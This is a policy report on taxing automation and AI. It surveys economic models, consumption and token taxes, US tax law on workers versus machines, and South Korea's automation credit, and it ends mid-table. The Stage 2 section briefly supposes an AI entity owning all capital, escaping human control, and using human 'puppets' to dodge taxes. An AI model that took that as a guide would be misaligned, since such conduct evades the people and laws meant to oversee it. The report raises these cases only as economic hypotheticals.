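In Beraja and Zorzi's model, automation lowers wages in some occupations and raises them in others, but firms do not lack customers. Workers whose wages fall can move to another occupation only when an opportunity comes up. Moving involves a spell of unemployment or retraining, and they are permanently less productive in the new occupation because some of their skills don't transfer. Their income therefore drops at first and partly recovers later. They would like to borrow against the recovery, but lenders won't let them.

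Firms weigh present and future income at the market interest rate, which ignores how badly some displaced workers need money now. Suppose slower automation would give a displaced worker $100 more this year and $110 less next year. At an interest rate of 2%, that is a bad trade, but a worker who has no savings and is behind on the rent might accept it. Because firms decide using the market rate, they automate too fast for the people they displace. The problem is timing, so a tax on automation can improve efficiency even if the government doesn't care about equality. The reason for the tax disappears once workers have finished moving to other jobs.

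Beraja and Zorzi fitted a larger version of the model to the US economy from 1980, when 56% of workers had routine jobs that machines could take over. In it, a tenth of workers initially change occupation each year, those who move lose 18% of their productivity, unemployment benefits replace 40% of earnings, and nobody can borrow. They set the cost of automation so that the wage gap between routine and other occupations grew as it did in US data. The model also came close to some figures they had not fitted, such as the share of workers in routine jobs after 40 years, which was 39% in the model and about 41% in reality.

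Half of the eventual automation happens within 16 years without a tax, and within 22 years under the best policy. That policy's tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to between 6.5% and 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. The early rates are close to the 5.1% that Rebelo and colleagues recommend for their first decade, although the reasons for the two taxes differ.

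The average gain is worth 0.20% of consumption. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. In theory the government could compensate the losers by also slowing the movement of workers into their occupations, but the numerical version of the model leaves this out because such programs often have mixed results. The average gain stays between 0.19% and 0.29% under several other assumptions, such as workers with smaller savings or automation that wears out faster. But Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper reported a gain of 4%, twenty times the published figure.

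How well these results apply to AI is uncertain. Beraja and Zorzi expect their argument to be strongest for technologies such as industrial robots and automated cashiers, which displace people with little savings. They note that language software tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily. But in their experiments, the gain from a tax was larger when the wage gap opened faster than it did after 1980, as it might with AI. They also concede that AI that displaces labor may be hard to identify.

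Their result implies only that the subsidy for automation should be lower for a while, not that governments should necessarily impose a net tax on it, since many tax codes subsidize investment for other reasons. They also mention making firms pay severance or higher payroll taxes after layoffs caused by automation.

### Could other policies do better?

If the problem is missing demand, a government or central bank might replace it. Falk and Tsoukalas consider a universal basic income, which in their model adds a fixed sum to spending. It raises every firm's profit but doesn't change how much a firm gains by automating one more task, so firms automate as much as before. This result doesn't apply to a central bank that responds whenever total spending falls. If the bank made up three quarters of the lost sales in the two-firm example, *ℓ* would fall from $40 to $10 and the correct charge from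 $20 to $5. Central banks can't always do this, since lower interest rates may raise inflation and rates can't go far below zero.

Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, study this response for the Bank of Canada. In their model, AI that makes workers more productive in their existing tasks reduces demand for labor in the short run, just as automation does. Unemployment can follow because wages don't readily fall. If they are right, a tax on automated tasks alone would miss some of the lost demand for labor.

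Falk and Tsoukalas also measure welfare by pay and profits, which leaves out customers. In their basic model, AI does each task exactly as well as a person, so the sector's output is the same after the layoffs, and the fall in spending only lowers prices. In the example, the price of a unit falls from $120 to $104, which benefits anyone whose income hasn't changed. For the case in which AI outperforms people, they acknowledge that their measure understates gains in real consumption.

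When the model includes customers, firms still automate too much, but for a different reason. Suppose a displaced worker who recovers half the lost pay does $50 worth of useful work elsewhere. Automating a task then frees $50 of work and uses $40 of AI, so it benefits society only while integration costs less than $10, which means 10 tasks per firm. The firms automate 40, far more than that. The waste comes from workers who end up idle or in less productive jobs, because customers gain in lower prices what firms lose in sales.

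How much displaced workers recover is also the main uncertainty in the model. If they moved into better-paid jobs, *η* would exceed 100%, layoffs would increase demand, and the correct policy would be to subsidize automation. Falk and Tsoukalas accept this but think it unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large, lasting earnings losses. But total spending also depends on people who get new jobs without having lost one. The economist Raghuram Rajan argues in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026) that such jobs could come from higher sales and from businesses that people could not afford to start without AI. He still supports a low tax on AI tokens, partly to offset the payroll taxes that firms pay only on workers.

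Forecasts of AI's effect on employment differ so much that a corrective tax set for one would be badly wrong for another. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe a modest scenario in which AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points by 2030, and an extreme one in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* models a labor market in which finding a job takes time, and finds that AI can either cut long-run employment by 23% or produce lasting growth with little effect on jobs.

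Foreign trade weakens the case for a tax in one country. When workers who buy imports lose income, some of the lost demand falls on foreign firms, and exporters depend less on local pay. If workers in the example spent 40% of their income in the sector instead of 80%, the correct charge would fall to $10. Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a single-sector model leaves out the damage to other industries, where displaced workers also spend less. They concede that a tax in one country could push automation offshore, and they suggest international coordination or border charges like those in carbon policy.

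The owners' spending matters for the same reason. If owners spent two thirds of their profits in the sector, the problem in the example would disappear, but Falk and Tsoukalas consider that much spending implausible.

Direct help for displaced workers might achieve the same result without defining automation, although someone would still have to decide who qualifies. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, wage insurance that raised the share of pay displaced workers recover from 50% to 75% would halve the correct charge on automation, and full replacement would eliminate it. They object that generous insurance weakens the incentive to retrain.

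Beraja and Zorzi agree that direct help would be better in principle, since a government that could give every displaced worker the right payment at the right time would not need a tax on automation. But they doubt that any government has the necessary information. They also calculate that matching their tax's benefit to displaced workers with wage supplements would cost about $19,000 per worker, or $1.1 trillion in total. Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for Trade Adjustment Assistance, an existing program of this kind. The $1.1 trillion overstates the cost to society, because most of it would be transferred between people and only the side effects of raising it would be a loss. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan presents one scheme as affordable for the government.

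According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, slow wage growth has little to do with technology, and the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position. Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that bargaining could solve the problem they model, because a union negotiates for a firm's own workers, while other firms bear the lost sales. Bargaining power could help more in Beraja and Zorzi's model, where the harm falls on the workers the firm displaces. They write that worker representatives on the board could weaken the effect, since the firm would then give more weight to its workers' current needs.

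## Taxing AI services bought by consumers and exempting business use

In the models so far, the government taxes machines to help workers. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how a government would raise money if AI did so much of the work that wages became a small part of the economy. They propose taxing AI when consumers buy it and leaving robots, computing power and business use untaxed, at least while people still do most of the consuming. Economists call a consumer's purchase final use, and a business's purchase of inputs for its own product intermediate use. A family that asks a chatbot to plan a holiday is a final user, while a travel agency that uses the same chatbot for a client is an intermediate user.

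### When wages become too small to tax

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In Stage 1, AI displaces much human labor, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. To see what this does to government revenue, they calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise. A higher rate takes more of each dollar earned, but people also work less, so beyond some rate the revenue falls. With the amount of capital held fixed, the maximum as a share of output is

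*R/Y = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))*

where *R* is revenue from the tax and *Y* is total output. The capital share, *α*, is the part of output that goes to the owners of capital, and workers get the rest. The elasticity *ε* measures how strongly hours of work respond to take-home pay, leaving aside that better-paid people can afford to work less. If *ε* is 0.5, a 10% rise in take-home pay leads to about 5% more work. Korinek and Lockwood give no value for *ε*, so the table tries three.

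| Value of *ε* | Maximum revenue, capital share of 40% | Maximum revenue, capital share of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52% of output | 9.8% of output |
| 0.5 | 46% of output | 9.5% of output |
| 1 | 38% of output | 9.1% of output |

All US taxes together raise about 25% of output. At a capital share of 40%, a wage tax could in principle raise more than that. At a capital share of 90%, it would raise less than half of that 25%, even at the revenue-maximizing tax rate, which would be above 90%. These are shares of output, however, and with *ε* at 0.5, a wage tax could still raise as much money as before if output had grown almost fivefold. Korinek and Lockwood accept that wages might rise in absolute terms, but think governments would still look for other revenue because inequality would have grown.

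Owners of capital also pay a consumption tax when they spend. In the model, a permanent consumption tax of 25% has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. Someone with $100,000 can buy $80,000 worth of goods either way. The tax doesn't discourage saving, because it takes the same share of money spent now and money spent later. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all its other taxes. They would send every household an equal payment, which would leave low-spending households better off.

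This argument supports taxing all consumption, not AI in particular. Korinek and Lockwood's reason for varying rates between goods is practical. If consumption taxes became very high, evasion would do more damage, so they suggest that governments might tax digital services, which are easy to monitor, at higher rates than goods that people can sell on a black market.

### When AI systems own the capital

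In Stage 2, AI systems produce most output and use much of it to build more data centers and power plants. People consume so little of the total that a consumption tax misses most of it. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme version in which one AI entity owns all the capital and people live on what the government takes from it. They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, because whatever the government takes now can't grow any further.

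In the basic model, the best tax rate is *1 − β*, where *β* is the weight people give to well-being next year relative to this year. The rate is 4% at the common *β* value of 0.96, and rises to 10% if people are more impatient, with a *β* of 0.9.

| Money for people | 4% tax | 10% tax |
|---|---|---|
| In the first year | $4.8 billion | $12 billion |
| 15 years later | $40 billion | $38 billion |
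| 50 years later | $5,670 billion | $563 billion |

The lower tax gives people less for about 15 years and far more after that, so the choice depends on how much they care about the later years. A 4% tax applies to everything the AI owns, not just its profit, so in the first year it takes $4.8 billion of a $20 billion gain, or 24%.

The speed of growth doesn't affect the best rate in the basic model. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people in the future richer and less in need of the money, and these effects cancel out. In a more general version the rate is

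*τ = 1 − βˢ · Gˢ⁻¹*

where *G* is the growth factor before tax (1.2 in the example) and *s* measures how readily people accept living worse now in order to live better later. If *s* is 1, this is the basic result. Korinek and Lockwood consider values below 1 more realistic, and with *s* at 0.5 the best rate is about 11%. If capital grew by 50% a year instead of 20%, the same formula would give 20%.

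In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), written for the book in which the paper will appear, the economist Matthew Weinzierl responds to a draft and asks why an AI beyond human control would let anyone tax it. The model assumes that the AI pays the tax and keeps investing the same share of its resources whatever the rate. If people remain in charge, Weinzierl doesn't consider the tax radical, since most countries already tax dividends, interest and corporate profits. Korinek and Lockwood offer two interpretations of the model that don't require an AI beyond human control. A few owners might be too rich to want to consume more, or a government or nonprofit might run the AI and spend the same share of its resources on people each year.

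Countries that import their AI could face part of this problem much sooner. Growiec and colleagues point out that the effect on inequality within a country is the same whether the gains go to an autonomous AI or to foreigners. An importing country can tax what its residents buy, but not what the AI's foreign owners spend in their own countries.

### Verdicts on five taxes

Korinek and Lockwood use the two stages to judge five taxes that others have proposed.

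| Tax | Example of what it falls on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services | A subscription to an AI assistant | Suitable in Stage 1, through existing sales or value-added taxes |
| Tokens | Each thousand words a model writes | Suitable in Stage 1 if only final users pay |
| Robot services | Home cleaning by a robot | Suitable in Stage 1, charged when the customer gets the service |
| Robots | Owning a factory robot | Mainly for Stage 2, and only on robots that AI systems own |
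| Compute | Owning AI chips | Mainly for Stage 2, on autonomous AI systems, with AI development exempt |

They compare taxing compute today to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would accept taxes on robots and compute in Stage 1 only if governments could not raise consumption taxes far enough. The conclusion about tokens also assumes that a tax office can count and audit them.

Some services don't fit the table neatly. Korinek and Lockwood list AI customer support as a robot service that a government could tax at the point of consumption. But a phone company buys the AI that answers its customers' calls, and the same proposal exempts the company from the tax.

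Following the advice to tax only robots that AI systems own would bring back the problem of definition. Two identical robots would be taxed differently if one belonged to a business run by a person and the other to a business run by an AI. Growiec and colleagues mention that an AI might operate through human "puppets", and appointing a director who signs whatever the AI decides might be enough to avoid the tax.

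### One subscription, two buyers

Most rich countries already have a tax that separates final from intermediate use. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025), all 38 OECD members except the United States have a value-added tax (VAT). Under a VAT, every business charges the tax on its sales but subtracts the tax it paid on its purchases.

Suppose the VAT is 20% and an AI subscription costs $100 a month before tax. A household pays $120, and the AI company passes $20 to the government. The household can't get the $20 back.

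A law firm also pays $120 for the subscription. That month it uses the service to prepare a contract and charges the client $1,000 plus $200 in VAT. The firm subtracts the $20 in VAT it paid on the subscription and sends the government $180. If a paralegal had prepared the contract instead, the firm would have paid no VAT on the wages and had nothing to subtract.

| | Contract prepared with AI | Contract prepared by a paralegal |
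|---|---|---|
| Client pays, including VAT | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| AI company sends to the government | $20 | $0 |
| Law firm sends to the government | $180 | $200 |
| Total tax | $200 | $200 |

The government gets $200 either way, so the tax gives the firm no reason to prefer either the paralegal or the AI. This is the production efficiency that Diamond and Mirrlees recommended. If the firm could not subtract the $20 and passed it on to the client, the client would pay VAT on the $20 too, and the bill would rise to $1,224.

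Under a separate token tax that exempted businesses, a household would pay the tax when it asked a chatbot to draft a will. It would not pay when it hired a law firm that used the same chatbot, because the firm would be exempt and its fee would not be subject to the tax. That would push people toward paying businesses to do things with AI instead of using AI themselves. A VAT avoids this by taxing both the chatbot and the legal fee.

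### Where the exemption leaks

The simplest abuse is to buy a family's subscription through a business. A lawyer who does this saves $20 a month, and the tax office sees only an ordinary invoice to a law firm. VAT rules generally don't let businesses deduct tax on private use, but a lawyer can use the same account to draft contracts and help with a child's homework. Few tax offices would audit a firm over $20. The temptation to cheat would grow with the tax rate, though, and Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to rise as wages shrink.

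A VAT limits the abuse somewhat, because a business that wants to deduct the tax has to register and charge VAT on its own sales. The economist John Horton calls such taxes "to an extent, self-enforcing" in Anthropic's post. A separate token tax would lack this check, since a buyer who claimed to be a business would owe nothing later.

A percentage tax would also miss free chatbots funded by advertising, because users pay no price to tax and the advertisers are businesses that deduct the VAT on their ads. A fixed charge per token would cover these chatbots, but the company would have to collect it from users who otherwise pay nothing or pay it out of advertising income.

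The exemption also fails to cover some businesses. Many countries don't charge VAT on banking, insurance, health care or education, and businesses that sell these services generally can't deduct the VAT on what they buy. At a 20% rate, a hospital pays $120 for a subscription that effectively costs a law firm $100, while neither pays VAT on wages. An ordinary VAT therefore already taxes automation in these industries, though it wasn't designed to. A 20% tax may not change much, and it would not have made the insurer in the earlier example switch to people.

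### A tax that leaves most automation alone

Korinek and Lockwood's tax doesn't need a definition of automation, only a way to tell consumers from businesses. But it exempts business purchases, and most displacement happens inside businesses, such as when a phone company replaces help desk agents or an insurer replaces claims staff. The tax applies to a family's chatbot even if the chatbot replaces nobody's paid work. Some consumer use does displace workers, for example when people use AI instead of a tutor or a translator. Overall, the tax avoids distorting automation because it leaves most automation untaxed.

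That is acceptable if the aim is only to raise revenue. Faivre and Cen consider the opposite design, a consumption tax on companies' own use of AI, for a government that wants to correct the harm from displacement. The law firm could no longer subtract its $20, and the tax would fall on AI that helps paralegals as well as AI that replaces them.

Korinek and Lockwood's model also can't show that taxing automation would be a mistake, because it leaves out other economists' reasons for taxing it. It has only one kind of labor, so a tax on machines can't narrow wage gaps. Everyone can borrow freely, which removes the problem that Beraja and Zorzi study. Layoffs at one firm don't reduce other firms' sales, whereas they do in Falk and Tsoukalas's model. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that their result on capital taxes depends on free borrowing and on each person's productivity staying the same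 over time.

They also say they don't analyze taxes meant to change the direction of innovation. Yet in discussing policy they cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which a robot tax encourages firms to develop tools that make workers more productive. They think this can help when redistribution is costly, but only until labor has lost most of its value. It would therefore have to happen early, when they advise governments not to tax robots. They don't explain how to weigh better tools for workers against the lost investment.

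Weinzierl thinks the choice of tax matters less than what happens to people without jobs. He argues that moving to consumption taxes would not be a great shock, because most rich countries have a VAT and the US income tax already exempts many kinds of saving. Korinek and Lockwood adopt much of this point in the later version of their paper and thank him for it. Weinzierl also doubts that equal payments to everyone would be enough, and would use some of the revenue to subsidize work, including meaningful work that is unpaid today. Korinek and Lockwood reply in effect that such subsidies make sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when they decide whether to work, such as social contact or a daily routine.

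Korinek has ties to Anthropic, an AI company that the proposal would affect. When he and Lockwood published the proposal in January 2026, they disclosed that he held an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and said that the company had no input into the analysis. In March, Anthropic hired him to lead research on how AI could change economic activity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, describes observers' concern that corporate backing can distort research and the solutions that researchers propose.

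Anthropic wrote in 2025 that taxes on tokens and compute deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) lists consumption taxes and levies on AI use only as candidates for when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, and says it isn't ready to advocate any of them. An exemption for business use would leave every AI company's sales to other firms untaxed. But the argument for that exemption dates from 1971, and VATs apply it to ordinary goods as well as to AI. Korinek's ties matter more for questions that the 1971 theorem doesn't settle, such as whether the harm to displaced workers is large enough to justify taxing the AI that businesses buy.

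## How the US tax code treats a worker, a machine and a program

Any new tax on the AI that businesses buy would add to taxes that already affect the choice between people and machines. US employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on robots or software, and since 2025 they can immediately deduct the full cost of most equipment and software. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the tax system as a whole favors machines enough to cause too much automation. Their main remedy is to change the tax rates on labor and capital, which a government could do without defining automation or AI.

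### Effective tax rates on labor and capital

Acemoglu and colleagues measure the tax on labor as the gap between what a worker costs the firm and what the worker gets. They add payroll taxes of 15.3%, including the employer's and employee's shares, to an average income tax of about 10%. They also count part of the cost of benefits such as health insurance as a tax, because workers value a dollar of benefits at about 65 cents. The total is about 25.5% of a worker's pay and benefits, or 33.5% if it includes the public support that people lose when they find work.

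For a machine, the effective rate is the share of its return that goes in tax. If investors want a return of *r* after tax and the effective rate is *τ*, the machine has to earn *r/(1 − τ)*, plus enough to cover the value it loses each year. The annual cost of owning it is therefore

*annual cost = price × [d + r / (1 − τ)]*

where *d* is the share of its value that the machine loses in a year. To estimate *τ*, Acemoglu and colleagues combined the corporate tax, the taxes that shareholders and lenders pay, the deduction for interest, and how quickly firms can deduct the price of the machine. They did this separately for equipment and software, for different kinds of business, and for investments that firms finance with debt or with shareholders' money, and then averaged the results.

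| Period | Tax on labor | Tax on equipment and software | Annual cost of a $100,000 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 25.5% | about 20% | $20,000 |
| 2010s | 25.5% | about 10% | $19,444 |
| After the 2017 tax cuts | 25.5% | about 5% | $19,211 |
| Best rates in the model | 18.22% | 26.65% | $20,453 |

The last column assumes, for illustration, that the machine loses 15% of its value a year and investors require a 4% return. Cutting the capital tax rate from 20% to 5% made this machine only about 4% cheaper to own. The gap between the 25.5% rate on labor and the 5% rate on capital is less dramatic than it looks, because the labor rate is a share of a worker's whole cost, while the capital rate is a share of only the machine's return.

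Acemoglu and colleagues assume that workers and investors respond about equally to taxes, which would normally justify similar tax rates on labor and capital. But they also assume that bargaining and other frictions in the labor market already keep employment too low, so the best tax rate on labor is lower than the best rate on capital. In their model, moving from the rates of the 2010s to the best rates raises employment by 4.02%, reduces the range of automated tasks by 4.1%, and improves welfare by the equivalent of 0.38% of consumption.

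At those rates the government has no reason to tax automation separately, as in Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem. Acemoglu and colleagues call for an automation tax only if the government cannot set those rates, for example because capital would leave the country. If rates stayed at their 2010s levels, the best automation tax in their model would be 10.15%, so a firm would automate a task only if that cut the task's cost by more than 10.15%. Employment would rise by 1.14% and output would fall by 0.10%. Output would hardly change because the tax would prevent only barely profitable automation, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation.

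This is narrower than a robot tax because it exempts machines in tasks they do much better than people. If the government can't lower the tax on labor, the policy in the model combines a higher automation tax with a slightly lower general tax on capital. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Lawrence Katz doubted that a tax office could identify the right tasks, even within a single category such as software.

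### What the 2025 tax law changed

About half of the fall in the capital rate between 2000 and the 2010s came from faster deductions. Under the ordinary schedule for equipment with a ten-year tax life, a firm that buys a $100,000 machine deducts $10,000 in the first year, $18,000 in the second, $14,400 in the third and the rest later. Bonus depreciation lets the firm deduct more in the first year. Congress introduced a 30% bonus in 2002, later raised it to 50%, and allowed 100% for a time starting in 2010 and again starting in 2018.

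The bonus had fallen to 40% by 2025 and would have ended in 2027. The 2025 tax law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, permanently restored the full deduction for assets acquired from mid-January 2025 onward, according to Thomson Reuters. It also reversed a rule that, since 2022, had made firms deduct research costs over five years, including the cost of software they wrote themselves.

The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates how this affected the tax on new corporate investment funded by an average mix of debt and shareholders' money.

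| Investment | Before the 2025 law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Packaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |
| Training specific to the firm | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% |

A negative tax rate is a subsidy. The rate on research is negative because firms get a tax credit for it as well as an immediate deduction. The rate on software falls to −23.3% if the firm buys it entirely with borrowed money, because the firm deducts both the cost of the software and the interest, and much of the interest goes to lenders who pay no tax on it.

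Comparing the Congressional Research Service's 1.8% with the 25.5% from Acemoglu and colleagues is only a rough guide, because the Service uses a different method and doesn't estimate a rate for labor. It expects the changes to raise investment only slightly, by about 1.4%. In its table, training a firm's own workers now faces the same rate as buying software, which complicates the idea that tax law favors programs over people. The Tax Foundation, a research group that favors low taxes on investment, points out that firms can't deduct every kind of training in full, so some training is taxed more heavily than the table suggests.

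### The same $100,000 spent five ways

Suppose a profitable company pays the 21% corporate tax and has $100,000 to spend on handling customers' bills. It can hire a clerk, buy a robot to process paper, buy packaged software, pay its own programmers to write software, or subscribe to a cloud AI service. It pays in cash and owes the 7.65% employer payroll tax on top of any wages.

| What the money buys | Employer's payroll tax | Deduction just before the 2025 law | Deduction now | After-tax cost now |
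|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's salary | $7,650 | At once | At once | $85,044 |
| Robot | $0 | 40% at once, the rest over several years | At once | $79,000 |
| Packaged software | $0 | 40% at once, the rest over several years | At once | $79,000 |
| Software written in-house | $7,650 | Over five years | At once | $85,044, less any research credit |
| Cloud AI subscription | $0 | At once | At once | $79,000 |

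The subscription row is an inference from the general rule that firms deduct running costs as they arise. The in-house software row assumes that the whole sum is spent on programmers' wages.

The company can now deduct all these costs on the same schedule, but it owes payroll tax only on the clerk, which adds about $6,000 to the clerk's cost after the deduction. The timing of deductions matters less than the political attention to it suggests. If Congress made the company spread the robot's cost over five years, the deduction would still save $21,000 of tax in total, and the delay would cost the company about $1,900 at 5% interest.

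None of these rules depends on what happens to the clerk's job. The company gets the same deduction for packaged software that replaces the clerk as for software that helps the clerk resolve more complaints. It owes payroll tax on its programmers' wages even if they are writing the program that replaces the clerk, and those wages may earn it a research credit. Tax law sorts spending by legal form, such as wages, equipment, research or services, because a contract or an invoice usually shows which form applies. Whether spending replaces labor depends on what the firm does with its staff, often some time after it files its tax return.

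Taxing spending according to its legal form can still influence what kind of AI gets built. Between 2022 and 2025, a company that paid programmers to write an AI tool had to deduct the cost over five years, while one that rented a similar tool could deduct the rent immediately. The rule favored renting over building, regardless of how either tool affected employment.

Firms also reclassify investments to lower their taxes. In another comment on the 2020 paper, the economist Eric Zwick described consultants, with their own professional society and code of ethics, who help companies relabel parts of new buildings as short-lived assets so that they qualify for bonus depreciation. He expected an automation tax to create plenty of work for accountants, whether or not it helped other workers.

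### Does the law still favor machines?

Muresianu of the Tax Foundation argues in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* that the tax code does not favor machines over workers. Firms could always deduct wages in full, he says, and the 2025 law merely gave short-lived assets the same treatment. Most long-lived assets, such as office buildings, still get less favorable tax treatment than wages.

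In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, Watson explains why full deduction need not be a subsidy. Suppose investors want a 4% return, and a $100,000 machine brings in exactly $104,000 a year later and is then worthless. Deducting the price saves $21,000 in tax, so the machine costs its owners $79,000. They pay 21% tax on the $104,000 and keep $82,160, which is still a 4% return on $79,000. If the machine brought in $150,000 instead, the government would collect $31,500 after giving up $21,000. Full deduction therefore exempts investments that earn only the return investors require, but still taxes unusually high profits. In the Tax Foundation's own model, making full deduction permanent for equipment and research would raise output by 1.1% and create 230,000 jobs.

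Watson also cites estimates by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that the average tax rate on labor was only slightly higher than the average rate on capital in 2018. The average for capital includes the tax on very profitable investments. For a firm deciding whether to automate one more task, the more relevant rate is the one on an investment that is barely worth making, which is now close to zero.

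Michel attributes the low capital rate in the 2020 paper largely to its treatment of timing. Bonus depreciation brings deductions forward, so firms pay less tax now and more later. Zwick raised a similar problem. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the corporate tax rate partly from the taxes companies paid each year, which fall temporarily when a bonus begins. The objection may affect their exact figures, but it doesn't overturn the general finding that capital is taxed at a low rate. The Congressional Research Service uses the statutory 21% rate, adjusts later deductions for the delay, and still finds rates of 1.8% on software and 3.3% on equipment.

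Michel accepts that the employer's share of payroll tax is a real difference between hiring and buying, but says workers bear most of it through lower pay. If the clerk in the example bore all of it, the salary would be about $92,900. Salary and payroll tax together would cost the company $100,000, or $79,000 after tax, the same as the robot. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people work less when their take-home pay falls, so employers bear part of the tax and have some reason to automate. The size of the bias therefore depends heavily on who bears the payroll tax, which the wording of the law doesn't determine.

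The best tax rates are even less certain than the current ones. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a 10% rise in investors' after-tax returns increases the supply of capital by 6.5%. Zwick pointed to estimates that imply a response at least nine times as strong. The economist Robert Hall argued that if the supply of capital responded without limit to returns, the best tax on it would be around 10% instead of 27%. The actual rate in the 2010s was close to 10%, although rates on equipment and software are now lower. Acemoglu replied that the best studies supported a response of about 7% to a 10% rise in returns, close to the paper's assumption, but agreed that the figure was uncertain. The gains from reform also depend on the assumed frictions in the labor market, and are about half as large if the capital market has equally large frictions.

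The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2020) rejects both the comparison of tax rates and the proposed remedy. It says that higher taxes on machinery would significantly lower wage growth.

### Closing the gap without defining AI

Lawmakers could bring the tax rates on labor and capital closer together without deciding what counts as AI or automation. In Brookings's summary of *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu said this approach was appealing because it would remove artificial incentives while "leaving automation decisions in the private sector."

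Governments could do this by taxing labor less. In the model, cutting taxes on labor instead of capital after 2000 would have cost the government about $46,000 per job created, compared with about $163,000 for the capital tax cuts Congress made by the mid-2010s. The Bloomberg Government commentary *Increasingly Automated World Demands Modern, Fairer Tax Code* (2025) proposes lowering the top tax rates on wages to the rate on capital gains, and funding the cut by ending the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited an asset. But the top rates apply to high earners, so this would do little for the clerk.

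Governments could also tax capital more. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026), a brief from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, suggests ending full deduction as one of several options. A stronger version would let firms deduct a machine's cost only as it wears out. The effective rate on equipment might then be close to the 22.4% that the Congressional Research Service estimates for land, which faces the full corporate rate. Owning the $100,000 machine in the earlier illustration would cost about 5% more a year than under current law.

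Wamhoff and colleagues illustrate the bias with a business that pays $500,000 over ten years for either a machine or an employee. The business can deduct the machine's price in the first year, even if it borrows to buy it, but it can deduct the employee's pay only over ten years. The Tax Foundation would reply that each deduction comes when the business incurs the cost. Interest explains much of the disagreement. If the $500,000 consists of ten yearly loan payments at 5%, the machine's price is about $386,000. Ten years of wage deductions, adjusted for the delay at the same 5%, are worth about the same amount, so a full first-year deduction by itself treats the two equally. But the business can also deduct about $114,000 in interest, which saves it about $24,000 in tax over the decade. Limiting the interest deduction, which Wamhoff and colleagues also suggest, would remove this advantage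 without delaying deductions for firms that pay in cash. They note that even many supporters of full first-year deduction worry about combining it with generous interest deductions.

At the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel want to tax investors' capital income more effectively, with options such as higher taxes on capital gains or corporate profits. They are more concerned with government revenue than with firms' choices. In the scenarios they cite, AI improves the federal budget most when income moves from workers to owners, yet debt still rises because the government taxes so little of that income. Higher taxes on shareholders would also have a limited effect on automation. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that US households directly held only 37% of corporate shares in 2018, and that most of the rest was in funds and accounts that owed no further tax.

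Slower deductions would affect some forms of automation more than others. A company that buys a robot would have to wait for its deduction, but one that subscribes to cloud AI would still deduct the bill at once. Unless the cloud company kept its chips in another country, it would have to deduct them more slowly and might raise its prices. Some proposals would limit deductions only for AI data centers, but they would again have to define what they cover.

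Higher taxes on capital would fall on all machinery and software alike, and lower payroll taxes would reduce the cost of any method that uses people. Neither would steer developers toward a particular kind of AI. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues find that equalizing incentives may not be enough if past policy has already pushed research too far toward automation. They conclude that the government should then subsidize inventions that create new tasks for people and temporarily discourage research on automation. They don't estimate the size of this effect, and the policy would require distinguishing between the two kinds of research.

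In *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) propose equalizing the taxes on labor and capital, then adding a national sales tax on the use of AI. An independent body would raise the rate if AI caused unemployment or if real wages fell, and could turn the tax into a subsidy if wages rose. Of the policies they compare, only this one improves welfare whether AI harms workers or helps them. But the sales tax would require a definition of AI use, and if the rate depended on unemployment, the body would have to work out how many people had lost their jobs because of AI.

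## South Korea's cut in tax credits for automation equipment

Most of the evidence so far on how firms would respond to a tax on automation comes from models. South Korea offers something closer to a test. In 2018 it reduced a tax credit for buying automation equipment, which made the equipment more expensive for larger companies but not for small ones. News coverage such as Tech Wire Asia's *South Korea first in world to adopt ‘robot tax’* presented the cut as a new tax, though the government still subsidized part of the price.

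### The credit and its revisions

From 2002, Korean companies that bought equipment to improve productivity could subtract part of its price from their corporate tax. The law lists this credit under "Special Taxation for Investment Promotion" (Korea Legislation Research Institute). President Moon Jae-in's government, which took office in May 2017, wanted to reduce inequality and withdraw tax breaks from large corporations. Starting in 2018, it cut the credit by two percentage points for medium-sized and large companies (Braun 2026, *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*).

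| Company size | Until 2017 | 2018 and 2019 | 2020 | Recent rate for general equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
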